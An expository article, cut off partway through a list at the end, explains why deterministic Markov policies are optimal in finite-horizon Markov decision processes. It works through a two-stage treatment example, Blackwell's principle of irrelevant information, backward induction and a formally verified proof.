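# When randomised sequential decision rules add nothing: deterministic optimality in finite-horizon dynamic programming

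## The decision problem and what the theorem claims

In a sequential decision problem, someone makes several decisions in order and learns something between them. A doctor picks a treatment, sees how the patient responds, and then decides what to do next. In the finite-horizon version, the number of decisions is fixed in advance. Chance partly determines what follows each decision, and the decision maker wants to maximise the expected total reward, which is the average total reward over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

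A policy is a complete plan for such a problem. A deterministic policy specifies one action for each situation, while a randomised policy specifies a probability distribution from which the decision maker draws an action. Choosing one action is the same as using a distribution with all its weight on that action, so the randomised policies include the deterministic ones. Under fairly mild conditions, some deterministic policy does at least as well as every randomised policy. This result belongs to the theory of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice under uncertainty, and to dynamic programming, which solves such problems by working backwards from the last decision.

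### A two-stage example

A small medical problem with invented numbers illustrates most of the ideas. A doctor first chooses treatment A or B. Some weeks later, the doctor sees whether the patient has responded and either continues that treatment or switches to the other. The course ends in success or failure.

| First treatment | Response? | Probability of this outcome | Success if the doctor continues | Success if the doctor switches |
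|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A | no | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | yes | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | no | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Success is worth 1 and failure 0, and a response earns nothing in itself, so a policy's expected total reward is its probability of success. A deterministic policy specifies a first treatment and one of two actions for each of the four rows, including the two rows that its first choice rules out, so there are 2 × 2⁴ = 32 deterministic policies.

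One of the 32 deterministic policies starts with A and never switches. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A doctor who tosses a fair coin at both decisions has a slightly higher expected reward, 0.525 (the average of 0.50 after starting with A and 0.55 after starting with B). So a randomised policy can beat a particular deterministic one, but the theorem compares the best policies in each class.

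### The general model

*Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) builds the model from a horizon, states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each stage t from 1 to T, the decision maker observes a state sₜ and picks an action aₜ from the set available in that state. The decision maker collects a reward rₜ(sₜ, aₜ), and the system moves to a new state s′ with probability pₜ(s′ | sₜ, aₜ). After the last decision there may be a terminal reward g that depends on the final state.

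The state has to contain everything relevant. In Puterman and Chan's formulation, once the decision maker knows the state and chooses an action, nothing further about the past affects the transition probabilities or the rewards. In the medical example, the second-stage state has to record the treatment as well as the response, because a responder who continues succeeds with probability 0.8 on A and 0.9 on B. This requirement is less restrictive than it may seem, because anything further back that matters can be added to the state. In the worst case, the state becomes the entire past.

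A reward may also depend on the next state or be random. In both cases, Shimkin (2011), in *Dynamic Programming*, replaces it with its expected value given the current state and action. This does not change the objective, which is already an expectation. The functions rₜ can also include a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

The history at stage t is the list hₜ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, …, aₜ₋₁, sₜ) of all states and actions so far, up to and including the current state. A decision rule dₜ turns what the decision maker knows at stage t into an action, or into a probability for each available action, and a policy π is a sequence of decision rules, one per stage. The value of π from a starting state s is

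v(π, s) = E[ r₁(s₁, a₁) + r₂(s₂, a₂) + … + g(final state) ], starting from s₁ = s and following π.

The expectation covers chance from two quite different sources. One is the world: patients respond or fail to respond whatever the doctor's method of choosing. The other is whatever randomness the decision maker adds. The probability of a complete course of events is a product in which the two kinds of factor alternate,

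d₁(a₁ | h₁) × p₁(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × d₂(a₂ | h₂) × p₂(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

For the coin-tossing doctor, the course "A, response, continue, success" has probability 0.5 (coin) × 0.5 (response) × 0.5 (coin) × 0.8 (success) = 0.1. A deterministic policy replaces each coin factor with 0 or 1 and leaves the probabilities of response and success unchanged. Actions can still vary between patients because they can depend on how each patient responds. A doctor who starts with A and switches exactly when there is no response will switch half of all patients.

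The factors pₜ depend on the action, but not on how the decision maker chose it. A coin flip used to choose the action therefore gives no further information about what will happen next, and it brings no reward in itself. In the lecture notes *MDPs, Markov policies, dynamic programming*, Mahajan writes the same model with explicit noise, so that the next state is a fixed function of the current state, the action and a noise term. The noise terms must be independent of one another and of the starting state, an assumption Mahajan calls "seemingly benign" but critical to the theory.

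### Four kinds of policy

Policies differ in the information they use and in how they select an action. A Markov policy uses only the stage and the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use everything in hₜ. A deterministic policy selects a single action, and a randomised policy gives a distribution over actions. Together, these distinctions give four classes. The history-dependent randomised policies contain all the others, and the deterministic Markov policies are contained in every other class.

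"Markov" in "Markov decision process" describes the environment, not the policy. Puterman and Chan point out that a decision maker who reacts to the distant past can make the sequence of states depend on it too, even though the transition probabilities do not.

Feinberg and Shwartz warn in the *Introduction* to their *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* that there is no standard terminology for policies. Some writers call a policy that does not randomise "pure", and some reserve "deterministic" for one that also uses the same rule at every stage.

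### The theorem and its four parts

Suppose the horizon is finite, there are finitely many states with finitely many actions in each, and rewards are real numbers. Then there is a deterministic Markov policy π* whose expected remaining reward, at every stage and after every history, is at least as high as that of any other policy, including history-dependent and randomised policies.

The theorem establishes that π* is optimal within the largest class of policies, which is a much stronger result than being the best deterministic policy. Puterman and Chan build this comparison into their definition of "optimal", and Shimkin's proof also compares the candidate with arbitrary randomised policies with full memory. The theorem does not imply that randomising does harm. Where two actions are equally good, a coin toss between them is also optimal, but it gains nothing.

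Several claims sit inside this one statement, and it is worth pulling them apart, because they fail under different circumstances.

The weakest claim is that randomised and deterministic policies have the same supremum of values, where the supremum is the smallest number that no policy's value in the class exceeds. This would mean that allowing randomisation does not raise the supremum, but it would not establish that any policy attains it.

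Attainment is the further claim that some policy achieves the supremum. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies (32 in the medical example), so one of them has the highest value. There are infinitely many randomised policies, since the coin may have any bias, so counting doesn't guarantee a best one among them. But once the two suprema are known to be equal, the best deterministic policy achieves the common value, so the supremum is attained in both classes. The counting argument fails when there are infinitely many actions. For example, if action n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., the supremum is 1 and no action attains it.

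The claim that the best policy can be Markov is about memory and is separate from the claim about randomisation. It adds nothing in the medical example, where the second-stage state already records the whole past, but it matters a great deal in longer problems. Mahajan's opening example is a system that wanders among five states, −2 to 2, at a cost that grows with the distance from 0. At each stage the controller either leaves the system alone or incurs a cost to push it towards the middle. Over five stages, a history-dependent policy would need 5⁵ × 2⁴ = 50,000 entries for the last stage alone, one for each conceivable history, whereas a Markov policy needs five, one for each state.

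Finally, π* is optimal from every history, not only from the start. UNH Elite Team's *Probability* (2025), a draft blueprint for a computer-checked version of the theory, uses different names for these two properties. A policy is "return optimal" if no policy has a higher value from the given initial state, and "optimal" if no policy has a higher value from any history. In the medical example, any deterministic policy picks one first treatment, so two of the four second-stage histories never occur under it. The policy could prescribe the worse action in both of them without changing its value from the start.

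Bellman (1954) stated the best-known principle in the subject, the "principle of optimality", in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*: whatever the initial state and the first decisions, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that results. Taken literally, this is too strong for a policy that is optimal only from the start. Shimkin therefore requires the remaining decisions to be optimal only at states that the policy reaches with positive probability. The theorem supplies a policy whose remaining decisions are optimal at every state, including those it would never reach. A doctor could therefore follow it even with a patient whom a colleague had started on the other treatment.

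### What the theorem takes for granted

Apart from finiteness, the result rests on four assumptions, and each of them can fail in practice.

The decision maker knows the probabilities. In Mahajan's formulation, the policy designer knows the distributions of the starting state and the noise, and the functions that govern the system and its costs. In statistics, the true distribution is usually unknown. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, defined a statistical decision problem by this feature, with the true distribution known only to belong to some class. "Highest expected reward" is then ambiguous until one specifies which distribution the expectation uses.

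The decision maker also observes each outcome and remembers what matters about it. Shimkin notes that the definition of a policy implicitly requires a fully observed state, and that a partially observed one leads to a more involved problem. A doctor who has lost the patient's file and can't tell whether the earlier treatment was A or B cannot carry out most of the 32 policies.

The objective is an expected total, so the decision maker is neutral towards risk. In Puterman and Chan's example, such a decision maker has no preference between $100 for certain and an even chance of $200 or nothing. They add that a policy that is optimal under one attitude to risk need not be optimal under another. For example, a football coach whose team is behind near the end may reasonably gamble, while one whose team is ahead may not. The case against randomising still holds for some objectives other than the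 expected total, but not for all of them.

Lastly, the choice at one history must not restrict the choice at another. A clinic that may switch at most a third of its patients violates this condition, because every switch it grants to non-responders leaves fewer for everyone else. Feinberg and Shwartz observe that dynamic programming usually can't directly solve problems that optimise one criterion subject to limits on others. The backward method treats each history separately, but a shared limit makes the choices at different histories depend on each other.

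### Where the result comes from

The problem grew out of statistics. According to Wald, until about 1940 statistical theory assumed, with scattered exceptions, that an experiment takes place in a single stage. Wald's theory let the experimenter choose the next observations based on earlier ones. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) studied the choice at every stage between stopping to act and paying for more information. Feinberg and Shwartz count both among the early uses of dynamic programming, before it became a separate subject.

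Bellman's argument for dynamic programming in the early 1950s was largely practical. Listing every possible sequence of decisions and comparing the returns is infeasible for all but small problems. It is also unnecessary, since a person acting today needs only a rule for what to do in the current state. In Bellman's 1954 paper, a "policy" is a sequence of decisions without randomisation. Probabilities over actions enter only in the last worked example, where two players try to ruin each other and the outcome depends on the opponent's choices as well as chance.

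Feinberg and Shwartz date the systematic study of Markov decision processes from a book by Ronald Howard, which introduced a method of improving a policy step by step. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) studied Howard's problem of maximising income over an unlimited number of days, then the harder case in which future income is not discounted. Two years later, he treated the finite horizon in a three-page paper on "memoryless strategies", which reduces the question to a fact about a single decision.

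## Why a coin toss cannot improve a single decision

Take the doctor of the medical example at the second decision, with a patient who started on A and did not respond. Continuing succeeds with probability 0.2 and switching with probability 0.4. If the doctor continues with probability q and otherwise switches, the chance of success is

0.2q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 − 0.2q.

This is highest at q = 0, when the doctor always switches. It cannot exceed 0.4, because it is always a weighted average of 0.2 and 0.4.

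### The averaging lemma

The same holds for any number of actions. Let u(a) be the expected reward from action a, given everything the decision maker has observed, and let a randomised choice select a with probability p(a). If M is the largest of the values u(a), then

Σ p(a) u(a) ≤ Σ p(a) M = M,

because the probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Lemma 4.3.1 in Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes is a standard form of this fact. A computer-checked version with the same number appears in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory MDP_reward_Util*, which uses the supremum in place of M and so also covers bounded rewards with no maximum.

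The supremum version does not guarantee that some action does at least as well as a given randomised choice. With the earlier rewards 1 − 1/n, no action reaches their supremum of 1, so a bound of 1 does not exclude a randomised choice with an expected reward of exactly 1, which would beat every action. A stronger version of the lemma excludes this case by showing that if a randomised choice has a finite expected reward m, then some action a has u(a) ≥ m.

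To prove that some action has u(a) ≥ m, suppose instead that u(a) < m for every action a. The shortfall m − u(a) would then be positive for every action, so its average would be positive too. But m is the average of u(a), so the average shortfall is m − m = 0, a contradiction. The proof does not assume that a best action exists, and it also works for continuous distributions, since a quantity that is positive everywhere has a positive average.

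In the example, a decision maker who selects action n with probability 1/2ⁿ has an expected reward of 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31, which is less than the 0.5 from choosing action 2. For any other randomised choice, some single action also does at least as well, although no action is best.

Some single action does at least as well as a randomised choice, provided the randomised choice has a finite expected reward. Suppose action n gives a reward of 2ⁿ and is chosen with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Each action adds 1 to the expected reward, so the total is infinite and no single action matches it. Bounded rewards exclude this case.

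### When randomising costs nothing

If a best action exists, the loss from randomising has a simple formula:

M − Σ p(a) u(a) = Σ p(a) (M − u(a)).

Each action contributes its probability multiplied by its distance below the best. A fair coin therefore costs the doctor 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 with a non-responder on A and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 with a non-responder on B. No term in the sum is negative, so the loss is zero only when every action with positive probability is a best action. (Under a continuous distribution, worse actions can also be possible outcomes, provided their total probability is zero.)

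The Archive of Formal Proofs proves the equality case differently, without assuming that a best action exists. Suppose a randomised choice is optimal among all randomised choices, yet gives positive probability to an action whose value is below the supremum. Some other action, not necessarily a best one, then has a higher value. Moving the probability to that action raises the expected reward, which contradicts optimality. So every action that an optimal randomised choice uses must reach the supremum. If randomising can reach the supremum, some single action therefore can too.

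### Why the coin must be independent

The lemma assumes that each action a has the same value u(a) whichever way the coin lands. Suppose the reward also depends on a hidden fact w, such as a feature of the patient that no test has revealed. Then u(a) is an average over the possible values of w. The coin's result leaves this average unchanged if the coin is independent of w. If the two are correlated, the average is different when the coin selects a, and M is no longer an upper bound.

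A card game in Mahajan's notes *Dealing with observations* is a good test. A dealer shuffles four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and deals one to a gambler and one to himself. The gambler looks at his own card and either folds, which ends the game at no cost, or challenges. If he challenges, the gambler wins $1 if his card is higher than the dealer's and loses $1 if it is lower. The last column of the table adds a light, not in Mahajan's game, that comes on exactly when the dealer holds the 1.

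| Gambler's card | Expected winnings from challenging | Best without the light | Best with the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

The difference is in the row for card 2. If a gambler holding the 2 tosses a biased coin and challenges one time in three, he expects to lose 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of a dollar. If he instead challenges only when the light is on, he still challenges one time in three, but he wins every time and expects to gain 1/3 of a dollar. Someone who recorded only whether the light came on in each hand where he held the 2 could not distinguish it from the biased coin.

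Information never lowers the best achievable expected reward. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves this by showing that a person who receives a signal can always take the action that was best without it, and that choosing the best action for each signal does at least as well. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) restates Blackwell's theorem that "garbling" an observation, or passing it through random noise, cannot raise expected utility in any decision problem. A randomised rule is a kind of garbling, because its action is a noisy function of what the decision maker saw.

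The coin must be independent of w *given what the decision maker has already observed*, and being independent of w is not enough to guarantee this. Suppose w is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A colleague tosses a fair coin and sends the decision maker a message giving the true value of w after heads and the opposite value after tails. Neither the coin nor the message alone gives any information about w, but together they determine it. A fresh coin, tossed after the observation and independent of everything else, avoids this problem.

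### Blackwell's question

In *Memoryless Strategies in Finite-Stage Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1964) began with a decision maker who observes a pair (x, y), chooses an action a and receives an income u(y, a), which does not depend on x. He asked whether there is any point in letting the choice depend on x as well as on y.

The decision maker gains nothing by using x when there are finitely many actions, because the payoff u(y, a) does not depend on x and some action maximises it for each y. But in Blackwell's formalisation of the problem, using x can sometimes help when there are infinitely many actions.

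Such a case is easy to construct when no action is best. Let x and a be numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and let the income be a. One rule is to copy x. No rule that ignores x earns at least as much as copying *for every pair* (x, y), because such a rule sets a to a fixed number below 1 for each y, and x may be larger.

Blackwell showed that the difficulty disappears if (x, y) comes from a known probability distribution Q. Rules are then compared by expected income, not pair by pair. If x is uniformly distributed whatever y is, copying it earns 0.5 on average, and always choosing 0.6 earns more. Under any other Q, copying earns the average value of x given y. That average is below 1, so the decision maker can choose it directly.

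This works for any rule f(x, y) because of the stronger averaging lemma. To someone who knows only y, x is still random, so f(x, y) is a random action. Its expected income is the average of u(y, f(x, y)) over x. By the lemma, some value x₀, which may depend on y, gives at least that average. Let g(y) = f(x₀, y). The rule g ignores x and does at least as well as f at every y, and therefore overall.

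If y can take a continuum of values, the values x₀ must also form a "measurable" function, meaning one regular enough to have an expectation. *A Mixed Value and Policy Iteration Method for Stochastic Control* (2013) points out that in some problems no Borel measurable rule selects a permitted action in every state. But if a randomised rule of this kind exists, a selection theorem of Blackwell and Ryll-Nardzewski supplies a deterministic one. A known distribution also makes the task easier, because exceptions with total probability zero do not affect expected income. A proof in *Universally Measurable Sets and Correlated Equilibria* (2026) uses this freedom to replace a less regular selection with a Borel one that agrees with it almost everywhere.

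### One principle for coins and memory

Mahajan states a version of the result that allows for a hidden variable and calls it "Blackwell's principle of irrelevant information". In Blackwell's notation, the decision maker observes x and y, and the reward depends on y, the action and a hidden variable w. If x is independent of w given y, the decision maker loses nothing by ignoring x. The proof reduces this to Blackwell's question by showing that the expected reward of each action depends only on y, since x does not change the distribution of w once y is known.

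One of Mahajan's exercises shows why that condition matters. In it, y and x each take two values, the hidden state w takes three, and there are three actions. The joint distribution of y and w is the same throughout. Without x, the lowest achievable expected cost is 1.75. Adding an x that is independent of both y and w leaves it at 1.75. Adding an x that is correlated with w lowers it to 1.70, because for one value of y the best action then depends on x.

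Checking the condition requires knowing the joint distribution of x, y and w. An agent who doesn't know it may still have reason to ignore an observation. *When Ignorance is Bliss* shows that an agent who knows only the distribution of the payoff-relevant variable minimises the worst-case expected loss by ignoring the observation.

A private coin is a special case of x. Let x be a random number, uniform between 0 and 1 and unrelated to the patient. A doctor who wants to switch with probability 0.7 can switch whenever x is below 0.7. If there are more than two actions, the doctor can divide the interval into one piece per action, each as long as that action's probability, and take the action whose piece contains x. Every randomised rule is therefore a deterministic rule with one extra input. The decision maker can ignore that input without loss because it doesn't affect the reward and is independent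 of w given y.

Irrelevant history is another special case. In Mahajan's five-state system, earlier positions have no effect on future costs once the controller knows the current position. At the last stage, x can be the full record of earlier positions, actions and the results of any coin tosses, and y is the current position.

Memory of an irrelevant detail is also interchangeable with randomness. Suppose a doctor continues treatment for patients who come on Mondays and switches the rest, and that patients are equally likely to come on any of the seven days, whatever their condition. A doctor who ignores the day and continues treatment with probability 1/7 produces the same joint distribution of conditions and treatments, and so the same expected reward. Shafieepoorfard, Raginsky and Meyn (2015), in *Rationally inattentive control of Markov processes*, prove a general lemma of this type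 by averaging over the irrelevant variable. The proof involves no maximisation, so the replacement preserves the value of bad rules as well as good ones. Replacing dependence on the irrelevant variable with a coin toss allows the averaging lemma to then remove the coin toss. If sicker patients tended to come on Mondays, the day would carry information about their condition, and the replacement could change the expected reward.

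The principle is also useful in problems where the main difficulty is proving that an optimum exists. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2014) studies teams whose members share one cost but observe different things. It first proves, under certain conditions, that an optimal combination of randomised strategies exists. If every member's strategy but one is then held fixed, the remaining member faces a single decision, so by Blackwell's result some deterministic strategy achieves the same expected cost. Repeating this for each member in turn gives an optimal combination with no randomisation.

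In Blackwell's application to problems with several stages, u(y, a) must include the rewards from later stages as well as the immediate reward.

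## The backward induction proof

At the last stage, only the terminal reward follows the decision, so the averaging lemma applies directly, and randomising over actions cannot give a higher expected reward than choosing the best action. The best last-stage actions determine the value of every last-stage history. Adding these values to the immediate rewards of the previous stage turns the choice there into a single decision too, so the lemma applies again. Backward induction repeats this step until it reaches the first stage.

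### The recursion

Let h be a history at stage t that ends in state s. If the decision maker takes action a and the system moves to s′, the history grows to (h, a, s′). The recursion gives every history a number V(h). It starts with the complete histories, those that include the final state, and sets V(h) = g(s) for each of them. For every shorter history, it computes a number for each available action and then takes the largest:

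Q(h, a) = rₜ(s, a) + Σ pₜ(s′ | s, a) V(h, a, s′),

V(h) = max Q(h, a).

The sum is over the next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions available in s. The action value Q(h, a) is the expected reward from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal value function V gives the highest expected reward still obtainable from h.

Both descriptions still need a proof. The recursion compares only single actions, and we have not yet ruled out a randomised policy whose value exceeds V(h).

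In the medical example, the table of success probabilities already contains the second-stage action values:

| History | Q if the doctor continues | Q if the doctor switches | Best action | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, response | 0.8 | 0.6 | continue | 0.8 |
| A, no response | 0.2 | 0.4 | switch | 0.4 |
| B, response | 0.9 | 0.5 | continue | 0.9 |
| B, no response | 0.3 | 0.6 | switch | 0.6 |

The last column then gives the action values of the two first treatments:

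Q(A) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60,

Q(B) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72.

The doctor should therefore start with B, then continue if the patient responds and switch otherwise. Finding this policy by backward induction required computing ten action values, whereas a direct search would compare 32 policies.

Treatment A has the higher response rate (0.5 against 0.4) but is the worse first treatment. If the doctor acts well at the second stage, both responders and non-responders do better on B than on A. With a response rate of ρ, A's action value would be 0.4 + 0.4ρ, so A would need a response rate of 0.8 to match B. A doctor who chose the first treatment by response rate would choose A and lose 0.12 in expected value.

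### Why no policy can exceed V

Take any policy π, which may randomise and may use the whole history. Write v(π, h) for its expected reward from history h onwards. If π never reaches h, this is what it would earn if someone handed the decision maker the problem at that point. For a complete history, v(π, h) = g(s). Otherwise,

v(π, h) = Σ dₜ(a | h) [ rₜ(s, a) + Σ pₜ(s′ | s, a) v(π, (h, a, s′)) ],

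where the outer sum runs over actions.

The claim is that v(π, h) ≤ V(h) at every history. It holds with equality at the complete histories. Suppose it holds at every history of stage t + 1, and let h be a history of stage t. Then

v(π, h) ≤ Σ dₜ(a | h) Q(h, a) ≤ V(h).

The left-hand inequality replaces each v(π, (h, a, s′)) with V(h, a, s′), which is at least as large by assumption. Since probabilities are never negative, the replacement cannot lower the average. The right-hand inequality is the averaging lemma, with Q(h, a) as the expected reward of action a. The claim therefore holds at stage t, and repeating the argument proves it for every stage.

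The proof uses the averaging lemma only at that right-hand inequality, the only step where it matters whether π randomises. The lemma applies because the coin affects neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities, so Q(h, a) does not depend on how the decision maker chose a.

The proof assumes an expected-sum objective earlier, in the formula for v(π, h), which splits the total into the reward now and the rewards later and averages the later part over next states. Rewards already received drop out because they are the same whatever the decision maker does next.

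Variance doesn't split in this way. Suppose the doctor starts with A and then chooses the better action. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the outcome's variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 after a response and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 after no response, which average 0.20. Before treatment starts, however, the chance of success is 0.6, so the variance is 0.24. The extra 0.04 comes from the gap between 0.8 and 0.4, which averaging the later variances leaves out. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats an objective that includes the variance of the total. A deterministic policy still attains the optimum, but it has to depend on past rewards, so it is not Markov in the original state.

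### A policy that attains V

Let π* choose, at every history, an action with the highest action value. Such an action exists because the action sets are finite; infinite sets need a separate argument. At a complete history, v(π*, h) = g(s) = V(h). Now suppose v(π*, ·) and V agree at every history of stage t + 1, and let h be a history of stage t. The formula for v(π*, h) then reduces to Q(h, a) for the chosen action a, which equals V(h) because a has the highest action value. By induction, v(π*, h) = V(h) at every history h.

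No policy's value exceeds V, and the deterministic policy π* attains it, so V is the optimal value function and π* is optimal among all policies. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) quotes the result in this form, as a standard fact about finite problems, before turning to games with very many players.

Some textbook proofs cover only deterministic policies. Singla (2022), in *Markov Decision Process*, defines a policy as a rule that assigns one action to each sequence of states. The counting argument correctly shows that a best such rule exists, and the recursion finds it. The upper bound above extends the comparison to randomised policies.

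In chapter 4 of his textbook, Puterman first shows that the solution of the recursion, which he calls the optimality equations, is the highest value over all randomised history-dependent policies, and that a policy that always chooses a maximising action attains it. The chapter then drops the dependence on history and presents backward induction as an algorithm.

### Replacing the coins from the back

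The same proof can be written as a procedure that makes any policy deterministic without lowering its value at any step. The procedure first replaces the policy's last-stage rule with a best action at each history. It then does the same at the stage before, using the new last-stage rule to compute the action values, and continues back to the first stage.

A doctor who makes every decision by tossing a fair coin has a success probability of 0.525. If the doctor instead chooses the best second-stage actions, the success probability is 0.60 when starting with A and 0.72 when starting with B, so tossing a coin for only the first treatment gives 0.66. Always starting with B raises this to 0.72.

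Replacing the rule at stage t cannot lower the expected total reward. The probability of reaching a history h at that stage depends on the earlier rules and the transition probabilities, and the replacement changes neither. Rewards from earlier stages are also unchanged. The replacement only changes the expected reward from h onwards, from Σ dₜ(a | h) Q(h, a) to V(h), which is at least as large by the averaging lemma. The total gain is the average of these gains, weighted by the probability of reaching each h.

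If the procedure always breaks ties in the same way, it ends with the same policy π* whichever policy it starts from. So π* is at least as good as every starting policy, which proves the theorem again.

The order of replacement matters. For example, a doctor might toss a coin to choose the first treatment, A or B, and then always take the worse second-stage action. Under that second-stage rule, starting with A succeeds with probability 0.40 and starting with B with probability 0.38. A doctor who improves the first stage first will therefore choose A, and correcting the second stage then raises the probability to 0.60. Each step raises the value, but the result is still 0.12 below the optimum. Working backwards avoids this because each choice is made against later decisions that are already optimal.

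Backward induction starts from the last stage, which an infinite-horizon problem does not have. For such problems with discounted rewards, Singla analyses "policy iteration", which computes the value of the current policy and then forms a new one by picking the action in each state that would be best if the current policy were followed afterwards. The proof considers following the new policy for the first i steps and the old one after that, and shows that increasing i never lowers the value. One pass may not reach the optimum, so the method repeats until the policy stops changing.

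At each history, the stronger averaging lemma supplies an action, not necessarily the best one available, that the original rule uses with positive probability and that does at least as well as the rule's average. Substituting these actions from the last stage backwards gives a deterministic policy that is at least as good as the original and takes only actions the original could have taken. For example, a doctor who always starts with A and then chooses by tossing fair coins succeeds with probability 0.5. Substitution raises this to 0.6. Reaching 0.72 would require starting with B, which the original policy never does.

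### When the current state is enough

So far, π* may depend on the whole history. To show that it need not, Mansour (1999), in *Markovian Policy*, uses another short induction on the recursion. At a complete history, V(h) = g(s) depends only on the final state. Suppose that V at stage t + 1 depends only on the state at that stage, and write it as Vₜ₊₁(s′). Then

Q(h, a) = rₜ(s, a) + Σ pₜ(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′),

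and nothing on the right involves any part of h except its last state s. The action values are therefore the same for all histories that end in s at stage t, and so is their maximum. The decision maker can choose one maximising action for each stage and state and use it whatever came before.

This step requires the rewards, the transition probabilities and the set of available actions to depend on the past only through the current state. It doesn't use the averaging lemma. If rewards depended on the whole history, the argument of the previous subsections would still give an optimal deterministic policy, but the policy might have to depend on that history too.

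A dice game illustrates the reduction. A player may roll a die up to three times, can stop after any roll, and receives the last number rolled in dollars. The player must accept the third roll, which is worth $3.50 on average. On the second roll, the player should therefore keep a 4, 5 or 6 and otherwise roll again, so the expected payoff before the second roll is (4 + 5 + 6 + 3 × 3.5)/6, or $4.25. On the first roll, only a 5 or 6 beats $4.25, so the whole game is worth (5 + 6 + 4 × 4.25)/6, or about $4.67.

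Whether to keep the second roll does not depend on the first roll. The stage does matter, since a 4 is worth keeping on the second roll but not on the first. A Markov policy may use the stage, so this policy is Markov.

Singla studies a similar problem, in which n offers arrive one at a time and the decision maker must accept or reject each immediately. Offer t is worth either a known amount vₜ or nothing, and the offers are independent. If the state records every offer so far, there are about n × 2ⁿ states, or 21 million for 20 offers. But rejected offers affect neither the reward nor the chances of later offers. A state that records only the current offer is therefore enough, which leaves 41 states (two for each offer and one for having stopped). If the offers were dependent, a rejected one could help predict the next, and the smaller state would not be enough.

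When every stage has the same states and actions, backward induction computes one value for each stage and state, and each value requires a sum over next states for every action. Singla's bound on the running time is therefore proportional to T × |S|² × |A|, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Mahajan's five-state system over five stages has 50,000 possible histories at the last stage, but this formula gives only 250 elementary steps.

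### All the optimal policies

The recursion also identifies every other optimal policy, including the randomised ones. Call V(h) − Q(h, a) the shortfall of action a at h. It is what the decision maker gives up by taking a instead of a best action, if all later decisions are optimal. For any policy π and starting state s₁,

V(s₁) − v(π, s₁) = E[ Σ (V(hₜ) − Q(hₜ, aₜ)) ],

where the sum runs over the stages and the expectation is taken under π. In words, a policy's loss is the expected total of its shortfalls.

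The formula holds because Q(hₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) + V(hₜ₊₁), given the history and the action. Each term therefore equals V(hₜ) − rₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − V(hₜ₊₁) in expectation. Summing the terms cancels the intermediate values of V and leaves V(s₁) minus all the rewards, including the terminal one.

The coin-tossing doctor starts half of all patients on A, at a shortfall of 0.12 each, and so loses 0.06 at the first stage. The second-stage losses are as follows:

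| History | Probability of reaching it | Loss from a fair coin | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, response | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| A, no response | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| B, response | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| B, no response | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.045 |

They add up to 0.135. Together with the first stage the loss is 0.195, which is exactly the gap between 0.72 and 0.525.

No shortfall is negative, so the expected total is zero only if every shortfall that can occur is zero. A policy is therefore optimal from the start if and only if, at every history it reaches with positive probability, it gives positive probability only to best actions. It may randomise among tied best actions, and it may do anything at histories it never reaches. A policy that is optimal from *every* history must choose only best actions at all histories, including those it never reaches.

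In the medical example, four of the 32 deterministic policies achieve 0.72. All four start with B and then act correctly. They differ only in what they prescribe after A, where just one of them is also correct. Since the example has no ties, a doctor who follows an optimal policy never actually randomises.

Choosing between two actions by coin toss loses no expected value only if their action values are equal. Equal immediate rewards are not enough. Both first treatments earn an immediate reward of 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected value 0.06 lower than choosing the better one.

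The formula also bounds the loss from approximately optimal choices. If every action the policy takes has a shortfall of at most ε, the policy loses at most Tε over the T stages.

### The computer-checked proof

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz have proved the theorem in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. The user supplies the steps of a proof, and a small trusted program, the kernel, accepts a theorem only if it follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. The proof is in *Theory Backward_Induction*, a file in their *Verified Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes* (2025). As Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) explain in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, an earlier Isabelle formalisation of Markov decision processes did not support random choices of action, which a comparison with randomised policies requires, so they wrote a more general one that closely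 follows Puterman's textbook.

The file assumes that there are at most countably many states and actions, that every state has at least one available action, and that the one-stage and final rewards are bounded. It is more general than the finite theorem because it allows infinitely many states, but narrower because rewards, transition probabilities and available actions must be the same at every stage. In principle, this restriction does not exclude stage-dependent problems, since the stage can be made part of the state and the set of states remains countable.

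The definitions come from Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2026), where policies may randomise and use the whole history. A policy's value is its expected total reward over random sequences of states and actions. The step that relies on the expected sum therefore needs a proof, and the file gives one by showing that this value agrees with the stage-by-stage formula for v(π, h).

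The main results are these:

- At every history, no randomised history-dependent policy earns more than the recursion gives. The proof is the induction above, with the averaging lemma at the same place.
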